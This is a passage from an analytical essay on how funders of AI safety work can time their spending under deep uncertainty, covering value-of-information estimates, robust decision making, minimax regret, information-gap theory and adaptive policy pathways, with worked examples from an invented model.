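On the two-drug problem, the regression gave about £235 from 10,000 runs, with a standard error of about £16. Strong and colleagues estimated that a nested simulation would need about 10 million runs to do as well. In a second, more complex example, the nested simulation took 1.8 hours and the faster of their two regression methods took about a second. That method becomes impractical if many inputs of interest interact, because each one multiplies the number of coefficients, so five interacting inputs with five coefficients each need 3,125. For those cases they offer a more flexible method, which took about three minutes.

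*Estimating the expected value of sample information* (Strong et al., 2015) shows that the same method works for imperfect studies. For each stored draw, the program simulates the result the study would produce if that draw were true, and the analyst fits the curve against the simulated result instead of the input.

Rothery and colleagues recommend simulating the study's faults too, including missing data and biased measurement. For example, an analyst valuing a repeat of METR's programming study should simulate the same bias in who takes part, or the repeat will look more informative than it would be.

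Cook and Corlouer's joint runs could have produced these figures with little further work. Cook had already scored spending rules on random draws, so regressing the scores on each input, such as the arrival date or the growth of money, would have ranked the inputs by how much a funder gains from learning them. However, he used few samples, which is when the upward bias is largest.

### A low-risk world or a high-risk one

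No value-of-information estimate seems to have been published for AI timelines or AI safety strategy. The nearest attempt is a health economist's 2022 essay for a competition held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by FTX. The fund estimated the risk of catastrophe, once AGI exists, at about 15 percent and offered prizes for arguments that would change its view.

The essay applies Carlsmith's six-step multiplication to the risk that an out-of-control AI disempowers humanity. The economist surveyed 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. For each of 5,000 synthetic forecasts, a program picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers. About half of these forecasts put the risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent put it at 50 percent or more. The headline estimate was 1.6 percent.

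The economist argued that the mean is misleading when a risk is a product of very uncertain probabilities. One low probability makes the whole product small, and the others cannot offset it because none can exceed 1. Most possible worlds are then fairly safe, and a few dangerous ones raise the average.

That description of the distribution is right, but it doesn't justify acting on a risk of 1.6 percent. When a program draws the steps independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so sampling cannot lower the mean. The mean of the 5,000 forecasts is about 9.6 percent. The 1.6 percent figure is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives great weight to forecasts near zero.

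One commenter used a coin game to show why a funder shouldn't base bets on the geometric mean of the odds when it gives the lower figure. A player wins $80 if two coins both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to land heads 2 percent or 98 percent of the time. The chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 percent, with a mean of 25 percent, and the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9 percent, so a player who used it would turn down the bet.

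Another commenter objected to the independent draws. If one forecaster gives each of the six steps a 10 percent chance, another gives each 99 percent, and one of them is right about AI, the risk is either one in a million or 94 percent, with a mean of 47 percent. Drawing each step's probability at random from either forecaster gives a mean of only 2.6 percent. The economist replied that correlations between the survey answers were modest. However, keeping each respondent's six answers together raised the mean from about 9.6 to 17.3 percent and the headline figure from 1.6 to 2.3 percent.

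The model's fixed structure also matters. Like Soares, some readers doubted that catastrophe requires a whole chain of steps, and thought a model with several separate routes to it would have given much higher numbers. The economist tested a version with four steps instead of six, which made very low risks less common and barely changed the headline figure, but this version was still a chain.

The essay's main advice to funders is to spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. The economist suggested that the answer might save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions, and that the most informative step to study was whether people could contain an AI that sought power. This ranking came from comparing the answers behind forecasts below 3 percent with those behind forecasts above 35 percent. It shows which step best separates low forecasts from high ones,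 but it doesn't include options or payoffs, so it isn't a value of information as defined by the formulas above.

The missing payoffs could change the advice. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 19 percent, and a precaution would halve it. If a catastrophe costs 100 units and the precaution costs 3, the funder should take the precaution at the average risk of 10 percent, for an expected gain of 2. If the funder learns the true risk first, it can skip the precaution when the risk is 1 percent. This raises the expected gain to 3.25, so the information is worth 1.25. If the precaution costs only 0.3, it is worth taking at either risk level, and the information is worth nothing. The economist wrote elsewhere in the essay that many ways of reducing AI risk would be cost-effective whether the risk was 1, 10 or 100 percent. Learning the true risk before funding those measures would have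 no value.

Despite these objections, choosing and learning still require different information about the risk. If the expected value is linear in the risk, as it is in p, a funder who has to commit now needs only the mean risk. The shape of the distribution matters when the funder can pay to learn more before committing.

Learning the overall level of risk helps a timing decision less than the essay implies. If a higher risk simply makes all safety research more valuable, it acts like the factor K and leaves the best schedule unchanged. Learning the level of risk helps if the risk also changes how returns to research build up, as difficulty does in Cook and Corlouer's model. The effect of difficulty in that model depends on the arrival date, so a funder would want to learn about both together.

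### What the figures take for granted

The estimated value of information depends on the distributions assumed for the inputs. If the funder in the invented model thought that p was 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.2 or 0.8, the best single schedule would still be 0.25, but the value of learning p would fall from 0.147 to 0.016. An overconfident analyst will therefore tend to undervalue the research that could correct the overconfidence. Correlation between inputs also changes the estimate. With a correlation of 0.6 between p and m, the value of learning both falls from 0.163 to about 0.09, and with −0.6 it rises to about 0.23.

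The calculation treats an input without a distribution as known, so it gives zero value to learning more about that input. Rothery and colleagues ask analysts to give every uncertain input a distribution, even when there is almost no evidence about it, and to include uncertainty about the equations where they can. The invented model has no input for the returns to training new researchers, so it cannot show whether those returns are worth studying, however important they are.

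"Perfect" information also covers only the inputs the analyst listed. A funder who knows that p is 0.8 still doesn't know whether AI will arrive early. Knowing that outcome would be worth 0.367, more than twice the value of knowing both inputs, because the funder could then use everything now or save everything. No study can provide all of this gain, because part of the uncertainty about the date is chance. An analyst who randomly draws the arrival date instead of the forecast behind it will report the larger figure and overstate what forecasting research could achieve.

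In health economics, analysts multiply a study's value per patient by the number of patients whose treatment it would inform, discounting future patients. Rothery and colleagues consider it hardest to judge how long the findings will stay useful, and forecasts of AI arrival may stay useful for only a few months. An analyst valuing such a forecast should treat the funders who would share it as one funder with their combined budget. Multiplying the value per funder by the number of funders would be a mistake because the funders' work adds to one total with diminishing returns, whereas patients benefit separately.

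Finally, information is worth something only if the funder would act on it. All the figures for the invented model are based on the assumptions that the answer arrives before the funder commits, that waiting for it has no downside, and that the funder can choose any early share from 0 to 1. Many funders have less freedom because of staff contracts, promises to grantees or a board that dislikes sudden changes. If the early share can only move between 0.20 and 0.30, learning both inputs is worth 0.028 instead of 0.163. Such a funder should pay at most about 4 percent of the budget for perfect information, and much less for a real forecast.

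## Choosing a schedule that is acceptable in many scenarios

To find the best single schedule, an analyst averages each schedule's value over the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. Two funders who share a budget may never agree on those probabilities, because forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades and nobody has measured m. They can still look for a schedule that does tolerably well for all input values within ranges they both accept.

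The best-known way to do this is Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed. Lempert and colleagues set out the method in 2003. In outline, it has five steps:

1. The parties list their options, their goals and the things they are unsure about.
2. The analyst runs every option through a model under hundreds to millions of scenarios, without first saying how likely any of them is.
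3. The analyst searches the results for scenarios in which a promising option does badly, and works out what those scenarios have in common.
4. The parties change the option or add new ones, and the analyst repeats the runs.
5. When some failures remain whatever the parties try, they ask how likely those failures would have to be to justify a different choice.

In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The method still uses probabilities, but at the end, when the parties have only a few options and scenarios left to debate.

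### Regret, worst cases and "good enough"

Step 3 requires defining what it means for a schedule to do badly. RAND usually uses regret, which is how far a schedule falls short of the best one for a given scenario. The table gives the regret of six early shares in each of the invented model's four scenarios.

| Early share | A (p 0.2, m 2) | B (p 0.2, m 10) | C (p 0.8, m 2) | D (p 0.8, m 10) | Worst regret |
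|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.717 | 0.422 | 0.717 |
| 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.158 | 0.374 | 0.124 | 0.374 |
| 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.211 | 0.335 | 0.097 | 0.335 |
| 0.32 | 0.016 | 0.291 | 0.288 | 0.068 | 0.291 |
| 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.521 | 0.189 | 0.019 | 0.521 |
| 1 | 0.166 | 1.539 | 0 | 0.054 | 1.539 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed around 1950, is to choose the schedule whose worst regret is smallest. As the early share rises, the regret in scenario B grows and the regret in C shrinks. Both are 0.29 at a share of about 0.32.

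Maximin, an older and more cautious rule, ignores regret and picks the schedule whose lowest value across the scenarios is highest. If a funder spends less than the whole budget now, the lowest value occurs in scenario C and is below 1. Spending the whole budget now guarantees exactly 1, so a funder who follows maximin saves nothing. This schedule has the lowest average value of any, and in scenario B it gives up 61 percent of what was possible. The choice under maximin depends entirely on scenario C, even though perfect planning achieves little there.

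Regret can also be relative, meaning the shortfall divided by the best attainable value. Lempert and colleagues point out that falling $100 short matters more when the best option earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. With relative regret, the large values in scenario B count for less, and the best share rises from 0.32 to about 0.48. At 0.48, the funder falls at most 20 percent short of the best attainable value in any scenario. Absolute regret is the better measure if a unit of V stands for the same amount of safety in every scenario. Relative regret suits a funder whose board will judge the result against what was achievable.

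A funder can also set a standard and accept any schedule that meets it, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Shares from 0.39 to 0.57 reach at least 75 percent of the best value in every scenario. The range is 0.31 to 0.65 for a 70 percent standard and 0.48 to 0.49 for an 80 percent standard. No schedule reaches 81 percent in every scenario. The best single schedule, 0.25, misses the 70 percent standard because it achieves 66 percent in scenario C.

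The standard is arbitrary, but a range of acceptable schedules is more useful to most funders than a single figure. It leaves room for considerations outside the model, such as existing contracts. It also lets funders see how much average value they would give up to improve the worst result. If the four scenarios are equally likely, moving from 0.25 to 0.48 lowers the average value by 2 percent and raises the worst result from 66 to 80 percent of the best attainable.

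Regret is also useful when the right equation is uncertain. An early share of 0.50 has low regret under both the square-root and the logarithmic curves, so a funder can choose it without deciding between the curves.

### How the list of scenarios affects the answer

Without probabilities, the result depends heavily on which scenarios are included. If the funder drops scenario C as implausible, the minimax-regret share falls from 0.32 to 0.18. Dropping B instead raises it to 0.73. Dropping a scenario amounts to giving it zero probability, so parties who could not agree on probabilities may also disagree about which scenarios to include.

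The minimax-regret share depends only on the extreme scenarios, so adding a near copy of scenario A to the list would not change it. The same addition would pull the best single schedule towards saving, because the average would count A twice. Minimax regret therefore protects the funder against someone who pads the list, but one far-fetched extreme scenario can change the result.

Lempert and colleagues argue that leaving out a scenario that matters is a worse error than including an impossible one, because the parties can later examine a decisive scenario and remove it. That advice is sound for the search, but not for minimax regret as a final rule. In the invented model, wrongly including C loses more than wrongly leaving it out. A funder who leaves C out uses 0.18 and, if C is true, loses 0.10 more than with 0.32. A funder who includes C uses 0.32 and, if B is true, loses 0.15 more than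 with 0.18.

The minimax-regret choice also depends on which options are available. Suppose the funder learns that existing contracts rule out any early share below 0.20. A funder following the rule would not have chosen such a share, but losing those options lowers the best attainable value in scenario B, so every remaining schedule has less regret in B. The minimax-regret share rises from 0.32 to 0.41, even though 0.32 is still available and nothing about AI has changed.

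Savage knew of several faults in the minimax regret rule. Lempert and colleagues list some of them: it may fail to rank the options, it ignores how many people hold a view, participants can manipulate it by misreporting their beliefs, and it can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. Their method therefore treats a low worst-case regret as a reason to look closely at an option. The parties then examine the scenarios in which the option fails before accepting it.

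### Bringing probabilities back at the end

Their main example illustrates the last step with long-term limits on pollution, using a simple model that divides the world into North and South. One promising strategy set a near-term target for emissions per unit of output and relaxed it if the cost passed 1 percent of GDP. The analysts ran this strategy through 2,278 scenarios, and its regret was above 2 percent in 51 of them. In those 51, the best alternative was a looser target that governments enforced regardless of cost.

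The analysts then calculated that the alternative would become the better bet only if each of the 51 failures were nearly ten times as likely as each of the other scenarios. The failures together would then have a probability of almost 19 percent, compared with 2 percent if all the scenarios were equally likely. Two people with different forecasts can therefore agree on the strategy if both are sure that the true probability is below 19 percent.

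The team also asked RAND colleagues to invent surprises that might defeat the strategy. The suggestions included a global epidemic and a technological leap after 2030, and the team had to change the model's equations to represent them. These surprises had only a small effect on the strategy's regret.

The same step works for a timing model. Suppose the funders have narrowed the choice to an early share of 0.25, the best single schedule, or 0.50, which meets the 75 percent standard everywhere. If AI arrives early, 0.50 is worth 0.207 more, the difference between √0.5 and √0.25. If AI arrives late, it is worth 0.268 less on average, with m equally likely to be 2 or 10. The two schedules are equally good when

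0.207 × p = 0.268 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.56. Above that average p, the funders should use half of the budget now. They need to agree only on which side of 0.56 they stand.

Ord's forecast and the expert panel's both put p far below this line, so their disagreement of more than a decade in the median date doesn't affect this choice. Only the upper part of Lifland and colleagues' range, 0.35 to 0.65, lies above the line. The choice therefore depends on how much to trust Lifland and colleagues, who have the shortest timelines, and on which part of their range to believe.

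The line depends on m. It lies at 0.32 for a funder who is sure that m is 2, and at 0.68 for one who is sure that m is 10. If the parties disagree about both inputs, they need the whole boundary, like the one traced earlier using switching values.

### Finding what the failures have in common

It is easy to see where a schedule fails when there are only four scenarios, but an analyst needs help when there are 40 inputs and thousands of scenarios. Scenario discovery uses a statistical search to describe the failures in terms of a few inputs. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the approach in 2010, drawing on the Patient Rule Induction Method algorithm.

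The algorithm starts with a box containing every scenario. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures in the rest. The analyst then picks one of the resulting boxes by weighing coverage (the fraction of all failures that lie in the box), density (the fraction of scenarios in the box that are failures), and ease of understanding. A box that restricts only two or three inputs is easier to understand than one that restricts ten.

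In the invented model, suppose that a schedule fails when it loses more than 20 percent of the best attainable value, and that scenarios are spread evenly over p from 0.2 to 0.8 and m from 2 to 10. A schedule with an early share of 0.25 fails in 3.8 percent of them. A box with p above 0.64 and m below 5 contains every failure, but only 37 percent of its scenarios are failures. A tighter box, with p above 0.70 and m below 3.5, contains 70 percent of the failures, and 85 percent of its scenarios fail. The second box gives a funder a better description of when the schedule fails, which is mostly when AI will probably come early and later AI labour won't be very productive. The 3.8 percent isn't a probability of failure, because the even spread was only a way to cover the ranges.

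*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two real uses of this approach. In one, a water agency in Southern California had a long-range plan that did not account for climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 scenarios and found that in 120 of them it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. The high costs occurred when three of the six uncertain inputs combined: less rain, less of the rain reaching the groundwater, and a larger effect of climate on imported water. A sweep that changed one input at a time would have missed this. Making the plan adjustable every five years cut the number of expensive scenarios to about 30, and some extra early investment cut it to 25.

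The other case concerned the US government's guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, Congress wanted to know whether renewing it would save or cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 inputs and found that the two most important were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the fraction of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to cover. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would cover nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would be expensive. In RAND's analysis, the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

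Someone analyzing a timing model should expect something similar. Cook could have used his joint runs to find which combinations of inputs make his best fixed spending rate fail badly, and whether those combinations can be described simply.

### Information-gap theory and its critics

In information-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the analyst starts with a best guess, decides what result would be acceptable, and then asks how wrong the guess could be before each option falls short. The most robust option is the one that tolerates the largest error.

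The best guess is the invented model's central inputs, p = 0.5 and m = 6. Both inputs can move up to the same percentage of the way towards the ends of their ranges. At 10 percent, p lies between 0.47 and 0.53 and m between 5.6 and 6.4. The table shows which early share tolerates the most error.

| Value the funder insists on | Most tolerant early share | Error it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.342 | 0.20 | None |
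| 1.2 | 0.32 | 17% of the way to the ends |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 1 | Any |

The more the funder demands, the less error any schedule can tolerate. A board can use the table to discuss this trade-off without assigning probabilities. However, the funder's demand almost completely determines the schedule, and there is no obvious reason to insist on 1.2 instead of 1.1.

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich made a more serious objection, that the analysis searches outwards from the best guess and stops at the first failure, so it never examines the rest of the range. When the funder insists on 1.2, the analysis picks the schedule of 0.32 after testing it only for p between 0.45 and 0.55 and m between 5.3 and 6.7, about 3 percent of the possible combinations. If uncertainty is severe, the best guess may be badly wrong, and a schedule's performance near it is weak evidence of its performance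 near the truth. Sniedovich also argued that the method is simply maximin applied to a small region.

Ben-Haim replies that the method sets no limit on the size of the error and shows how each option holds up at every level of demand. He also distinguishes it from maximin, which requires a known worst case. The whole curve does contain more information than a single row of the table, but the starting point is no less important. An analyst who uses the method for a timing model should repeat it from several rival guesses, such as the forecasts of Ord and of Lifland and colleagues, and check whether the same schedule ranks first each time.

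### Comparisons between the methods

In 2007, Lempert and Myles Collins compared several approaches on a small problem. A town gains by letting pollution run into a lake, but above some unknown level of pollution the lake changes suddenly and may never recover. They tested the schedule with the highest expected value, a precautionary policy, and three definitions of robustness: giving up some performance for less sensitivity to assumptions, doing acceptably in many scenarios, and keeping options open. The three robust approaches led to similar policies. These were preferable to the schedule with the highest expected value only when the uncertainty was deep enough and the set of options rich enough.

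In the invented model, the only choice is how to split one budget, so a funder can protect against scenario C only by giving up value in B. A robust method is more useful when the parties can come up with options that avoid this trade-off.

In 2012, Jim Hall, Lempert and colleagues compared Robust Decision Making with information-gap theory by using both to choose paths for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might have a threshold at an unknown point. The recommendations were similar but not identical. The methods differed in the order of their steps, in how they treated gains and losses, and in how they handled partial information about probabilities. Lempert helped invent Robust Decision Making, so the finding that the methods differ deserves more weight than any verdict on which is better.

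In 2018, Cameron McPhail and colleagues found that measures of robustness rank the same options differently because of three choices, which are whether to measure performance itself or regret, how much weight to give bad scenarios, and whether to prefer a high result or a steady one. They tested this explanation on a water supply in Adelaide, a regulated lake in Italy and flood defences on a river modelled on the Rhine. In the invented model, the first two choices alone can move the early share from 0.32 to 1. An analyst who calls a schedule robust should therefore say which measure it satisfies. Cook's "robust" spending rates, for example, seem to be those with the highest average value, which is a different property from those above.

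### Does every choice imply probabilities?

A Bayesian, who expresses all uncertainty as probabilities, would object that the funder cannot avoid using them. Anyone whose choices are consistent acts as if they had assigned probabilities, so the funder may as well state those probabilities and check whether they are reasonable.

In the invented model, a funder who uses everything now because of maximin acts like someone who maximises expected value and thinks scenario C is at least 83 percent likely, if the other three are equally likely. Other probabilities for those three can lower this threshold, but never below 50 percent. The minimax-regret share of 0.32 maximises expected value for a funder who gives C a probability of 65 percent, B 35 percent, and A and D zero, and few people would say they hold those beliefs.

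The objection succeeds against minimax regret as a final rule. When contracts ruled out shares below 0.20, the chosen share moved to 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 70 percent for C. That probability should depend on evidence about AI, not on a funder's contracts.

Defenders of robust methods reply that different probabilities often lead to the same schedule, so demanding an exact figure creates arguments that don't affect the decision. It is much easier to judge whether the probability is above or below 0.56. Defenders also argue that Bayesian theory describes a single person and doesn't say whose probabilities a group should use, and a funder, a laboratory and a regulator may have none in common. Lempert and colleagues accept the theory and object only to the order of work, describing their method as "consistent with Bayesian theory but inverting Bayesian practice".

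In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests, because a funder can find a robust schedule first and then work out which beliefs would make it the best choice. If m is equally likely to be 2 or 10 and independent of p, an early share of 0.48 is best for someone whose average p is 0.61. A funder who finds 0.61 a little high may still accept the schedule for its protection against scenario C, but one who finds 0.61 absurd should reject it, however good its worst case is.

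### Belief and plausibility

Another approach still expresses uncertainty in numbers but doesn't require experts to give a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends this approach for estimates of AI catastrophe. It uses two quantities. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

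Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. Someone who generalises from the visible sides would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from ignorance of the other three sides and would close if the person saw them.

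An expert can express a belief about an event as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then C / (C + N). In one study, a group worried about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same C of 0.0005. The sceptics' values for C, N and I could be 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the worried group's 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. The groups would then agree on the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it, but nobody asked them the questions that would show whether this is so.

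The same idea applies to the input p. A forecaster who reports 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 has a probability of 0.5, a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 0.8, which are the central value and the two ends of the range in the invented model. Another forecaster could report 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives the same probability with no ignorance. A Monte Carlo run that used only the 0.5 would give the same result for both.

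A funder who has a belief and a plausibility still needs a rule for choosing a schedule. With m at 6, planning for the plausibility means using 0.91 of the budget now, and planning for the belief means using 0.01. Minimax regret over the belief and plausibility gives 0.28, and the probability of 0.5 gives 0.20. Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, especially after an analyst has combined experts who contradict each other.

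Combining experts' judgements is the weakest part of the approach. Suppose one expert assigns 15 percent to a catastrophe and another assigns 20 percent. If both assign the rest to ignorance, the combined belief is 32 percent. If both assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, the standard formula, Dempster's rule, gives 4.2 percent, and an alternative, Yager's rule, gives a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent. These formulas assume that the experts are independent sources of evidence, but AI forecasters who read the same papers are not. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests a method that works more like averaging.

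Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts may be less accurate with these quantities than with probabilities, which they have practised more. The strongest argument for the approach is that it makes people say how much they don't know. Before fitting any distribution, a funder can get most of this benefit by also asking forecasters to rate separately how strong the evidence is for and against early arrival.

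### Use in AI policy so far

Planners have long used robust methods for water, energy, floods and defence, but these methods have barely reached AI policy. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) makes a general case for using them in a period of rapid change. He argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust in experts when surprises are certain.

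Max Reddel's *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* recommends the methods for AI governance and other global risks. A commenter there objected that the choice of worst cases is arbitrary. Reddel agreed, and also agreed that planning for wildly unrealistic cases would do harm, but noted that researchers have methods for selecting relevant scenarios. The deletion of scenario C shows why the objection matters. Scenario discovery partly answers it by searching stated ranges for failures instead of relying on someone's imagination, but a person still has to set the ranges.

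*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal, describes an open-source model of AI governance that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios. Policy institutes would adapt the model and use it to look for conditions in which their plans fail. The proposal's author was not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance and saw two main risks. Institutes might not have the staff to use the model, and if many of them built on it, they would share its blind spots and all fail together.

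No published timing model seems to have gone through the full cycle, which is unsurprising if nobody has done this for AI governance in general. The main obstacle is probably getting funders who disagree to state together which scenarios they accept as possible and what result they would call a failure. The technical work is probably easier, since Cook had already scored simple schedules on random draws in 2022.

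## Plans that change when evidence arrives

In all the methods so far, the funder commits to a schedule at the start. But real funders make grants every year and can look at new evidence in between. An adaptive plan fixes the first steps and states in advance which observations will change the later ones.

### Fixed schedules and rules

A fixed schedule sets the amount to spend each year, such as 8 percent of capital until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. A rule makes each year's amount depend on what the funder has observed by then. For example, a funder might spend 5 percent a year, rising to 15 percent if the median forecast for AGI is less than five years away.

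Most timing models produce fixed schedules because these are much easier to compute than rules that respond to evidence. Cook and Corlouer solve for two spending paths, one for research and one for influence. With one rate per year for each path, that is 156 numbers for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. A rule must specify spending for every situation the funder might be in. With 20 possible levels each for money, research, influence and the forecast arrival date, there are 160,000 situations every year, or about 12 million over the whole period.

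A fixed schedule is also the right solution in Cook and Corlouer's model. Until AGI is close, the funder in the model learns only that it has not arrived yet. The schedule already allows for that, so a rule for changing the plan as evidence arrives would have nothing to respond to. Real funders also see new forecasts, research results and measurements of AI systems.

A common compromise is to rerun the model every year with updated inputs and follow only the first year of each new schedule. This is better than keeping an old schedule, but every run still assumes that the funder will learn nothing more, so no schedule holds money back on the grounds that next year's evidence might show a better use for it.

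### Choices that cannot be undone

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area. Development is irreversible, whereas preserving the area leaves the option to develop it later. If better information is coming, even a decision-maker who cares only about average results should therefore be more reluctant to develop than the average benefits suggest. Arrow and Fisher called this extra reason to wait quasi-option value. Claude Henry showed independently in the same year that replacing uncertain quantities with their averages biases a decision towards the irreversible choice.

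If the argument applied directly, it would favour saving, because a funder can spend saved money later but cannot recover money already spent. Research can also go out of date, and a grant to a new field creates jobs and expectations that are hard to undo.

But waiting is also irreversible. The natural area will still be there next year, but a year of safety research that nobody did is lost if AI arrives early. Ord's point about serial depth implies that extra money later cannot make up for this loss. Influence over AI developers also gets more expensive over time. Cook guessed that it would eventually cost 50 times as much per unit as in 2015, although influence bought early also fades quickly.

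The direction of the effect therefore depends on which loss is larger. Some spending avoids the dilemma because it creates options. For example, a group that has trained people to check AI-generated research can decide later how much of that research to buy.

### How much waiting may cost

In the invented model, the best single schedule uses 0.25 of the budget now and is worth 1.277. A funder who first receives a forecast of p that is right four times in five can expect 1.329. If waiting for the forecast loses a fraction c of the total value, waiting is better only when

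1.329 × (1 − c) > 1.277

which gives c < 0.039. If waiting costs more than about 4 percent of the total value, the funder should commit now. The limit rises with the quality of the forecast, from about half a percent for one that is right 60 percent of the time to 10 percent for one that reveals p exactly.

The funder can also fund some work while waiting. Suppose the forecast arrives partway through the early period, when the funder can still add early work but cannot take back what is already spent. The best early share is 0.07 if the forecast puts p at 0.2, and 0.65 if it puts p at 0.8. Since the best share is at least 0.07 in both cases, the funder can spend that much immediately and lose nothing.

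A funder who reruns the model would start with 0.25. That is too much if the report turns out to be 0.2, and the expected value falls from 1.329 to 1.308. The funder therefore gains 0.021 here by keeping the option open.

The calculation changes if early work started after the report is worth less than work started at once. The table compares four plans.

| Plan | Late start costs nothing | Late-started work loses a fifth of its value | Late-started work loses half |
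|---|---|---|---|
| Use 0.25 now and never adjust | 1.277 | 1.277 | 1.277 |
| Do nothing until the forecast arrives | 1.329 | 1.290 | 1.233 |
| Use 0.25 now, then add more if the forecast calls for it | 1.308 | 1.289 | 1.277 |
| Take the best first step, then adjust | 1.329 | 1.300 | 1.277 |

If late-started work loses a fifth of its value, the best first step is 0.10. The funder stops there after a report of 0.2 and raises the total to about 0.53 after a report of 0.8. If late-started work loses half its value, the best first step is 0.25 and no report justifies adding to it, so the adaptive plan matches the best single schedule. Doing nothing while waiting becomes worse than committing when late-started work loses a little more than a quarter of its value.

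### Cook and Corlouer's warning period

In Cook and Corlouer's main model, the funder can react to evidence only through an optional "fire alarm" that reveals the arrival date shortly beforehand. Cook guessed that the warning would last half a year, with a 90 percent range from one month to two years. He based this on how far a less cautious laboratory would be behind a leader that was holding back an AGI system. He expected the funder to spend only a tenth of its money in that time, partly because some of it would be tied up in investments.

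Spending 10 percent of the money during a six-month warning gave 36 percent more utility than having no warning, and spending 20 percent during a one-year warning gave 56 percent more. The yearly spending rate is the same in both cases, so the extra gain comes from the longer warning.

Most of the gain seems to come from the assumption that people would have some time to act on a reliable warning, so these figures do not show that money saved for the warning period is worth much. The exponents for returns to spending in that period are guesses, 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 in normal times. With the warning-period exponents, a funder who had saved only 1 percent as much would still get about 79 percent of the research and 63 percent of the influence.

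This may also explain why a warning raised the spending recommended beforehand, a result Cook and Corlouer called perhaps unexpected. In their equations, doubling the existing stock of research makes work during the warning period 1.23 times as productive. Early research therefore becomes more valuable, while saved money gains little.

Cook listed reasons why the returns might instead be better than normal. People would know what AGI looked like, and funders could carry out a plan they had already refined. Someone who expects AI systems to do good safety research in the final months should set the returns much higher, which strengthens the case for saving. The model also leaves out false alarms, though a real funder would see ambiguous evidence and could spend the reserve too soon.

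### From a warning to a set of pathways

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways is a planning method for decisions with many possible turning points. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues set it out in 2013, using water management in the Rhine delta as their example. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) traces how the UN's climate science panel has increasingly used this family of methods over 25 years, partly to include less certain information that matters for policy.

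In outline, the planners:

1. state their goals and the uncertainties that could stop them from reaching those goals;
2. list the available actions;
3. work out the conditions under which each action stops being adequate;
4. join the actions into pathways, showing which actions are still possible after each of those points;
5. choose a preferred pathway, and take small steps that keep the others open;
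6. choose signals to watch and a trigger for each change, meaning the value of the signal at which they will act;
7. begin the first actions, monitor the signals and revise the plan.

The third step separates the condition under which a plan stops being adequate from the date when that condition is met. A dike may be adequate until the sea has risen by half a metre, whether that takes 40 years or 90. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on the plan. When a model is available, Robust Decision Making's search for failures can identify these conditions.

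This sketch is for an imaginary safety research group with some staff and a cash reserve. The thresholds are invented, except for 0.65, which is the switching value of p in the invented model when m is 6.

| Current action | Stops being adequate when | Signal | Trigger | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do most of the research | AI agents produce three times as much sound research per dollar | The group's own trial every three months | Twice as much per dollar | Spend the reserve on agents, with staff checking the work |
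| Keep the reserve for AI labour | The chance that dangerous systems arrive before the group can use the reserve passes 0.65 | Several published forecasts | 0.5 | Spend it now on work that helps within a year |
| Agents do most of the research | Staff can no longer tell good work from bad | The share of deliberately planted errors that staff find | Below 80 percent in two tests running | Stop expanding and work on better checking |

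The group can now begin several steps that take few resources, because more than one pathway needs them. It can negotiate access to AI systems, list projects that agents could take over, and train staff to check the agents' work.

Each trigger comes before the limit at which the action stops being adequate, because changing course takes time. If a signal doubles every D months and the group needs L months to measure it and change course, the trigger should be the limit divided by 2^(L/D). Suppose the group thinks staff-led research stops being adequate once AI can do software tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If the length of these tasks doubles every four months and the group needs seven months to measure it and change course, the trigger is 160 / 2^(7/4), or about 48 hours. The trigger would be about 32 hours with a doubling time of three months, and 80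 hours with a doubling time of seven.

### Testing METR's time horizon as a signal

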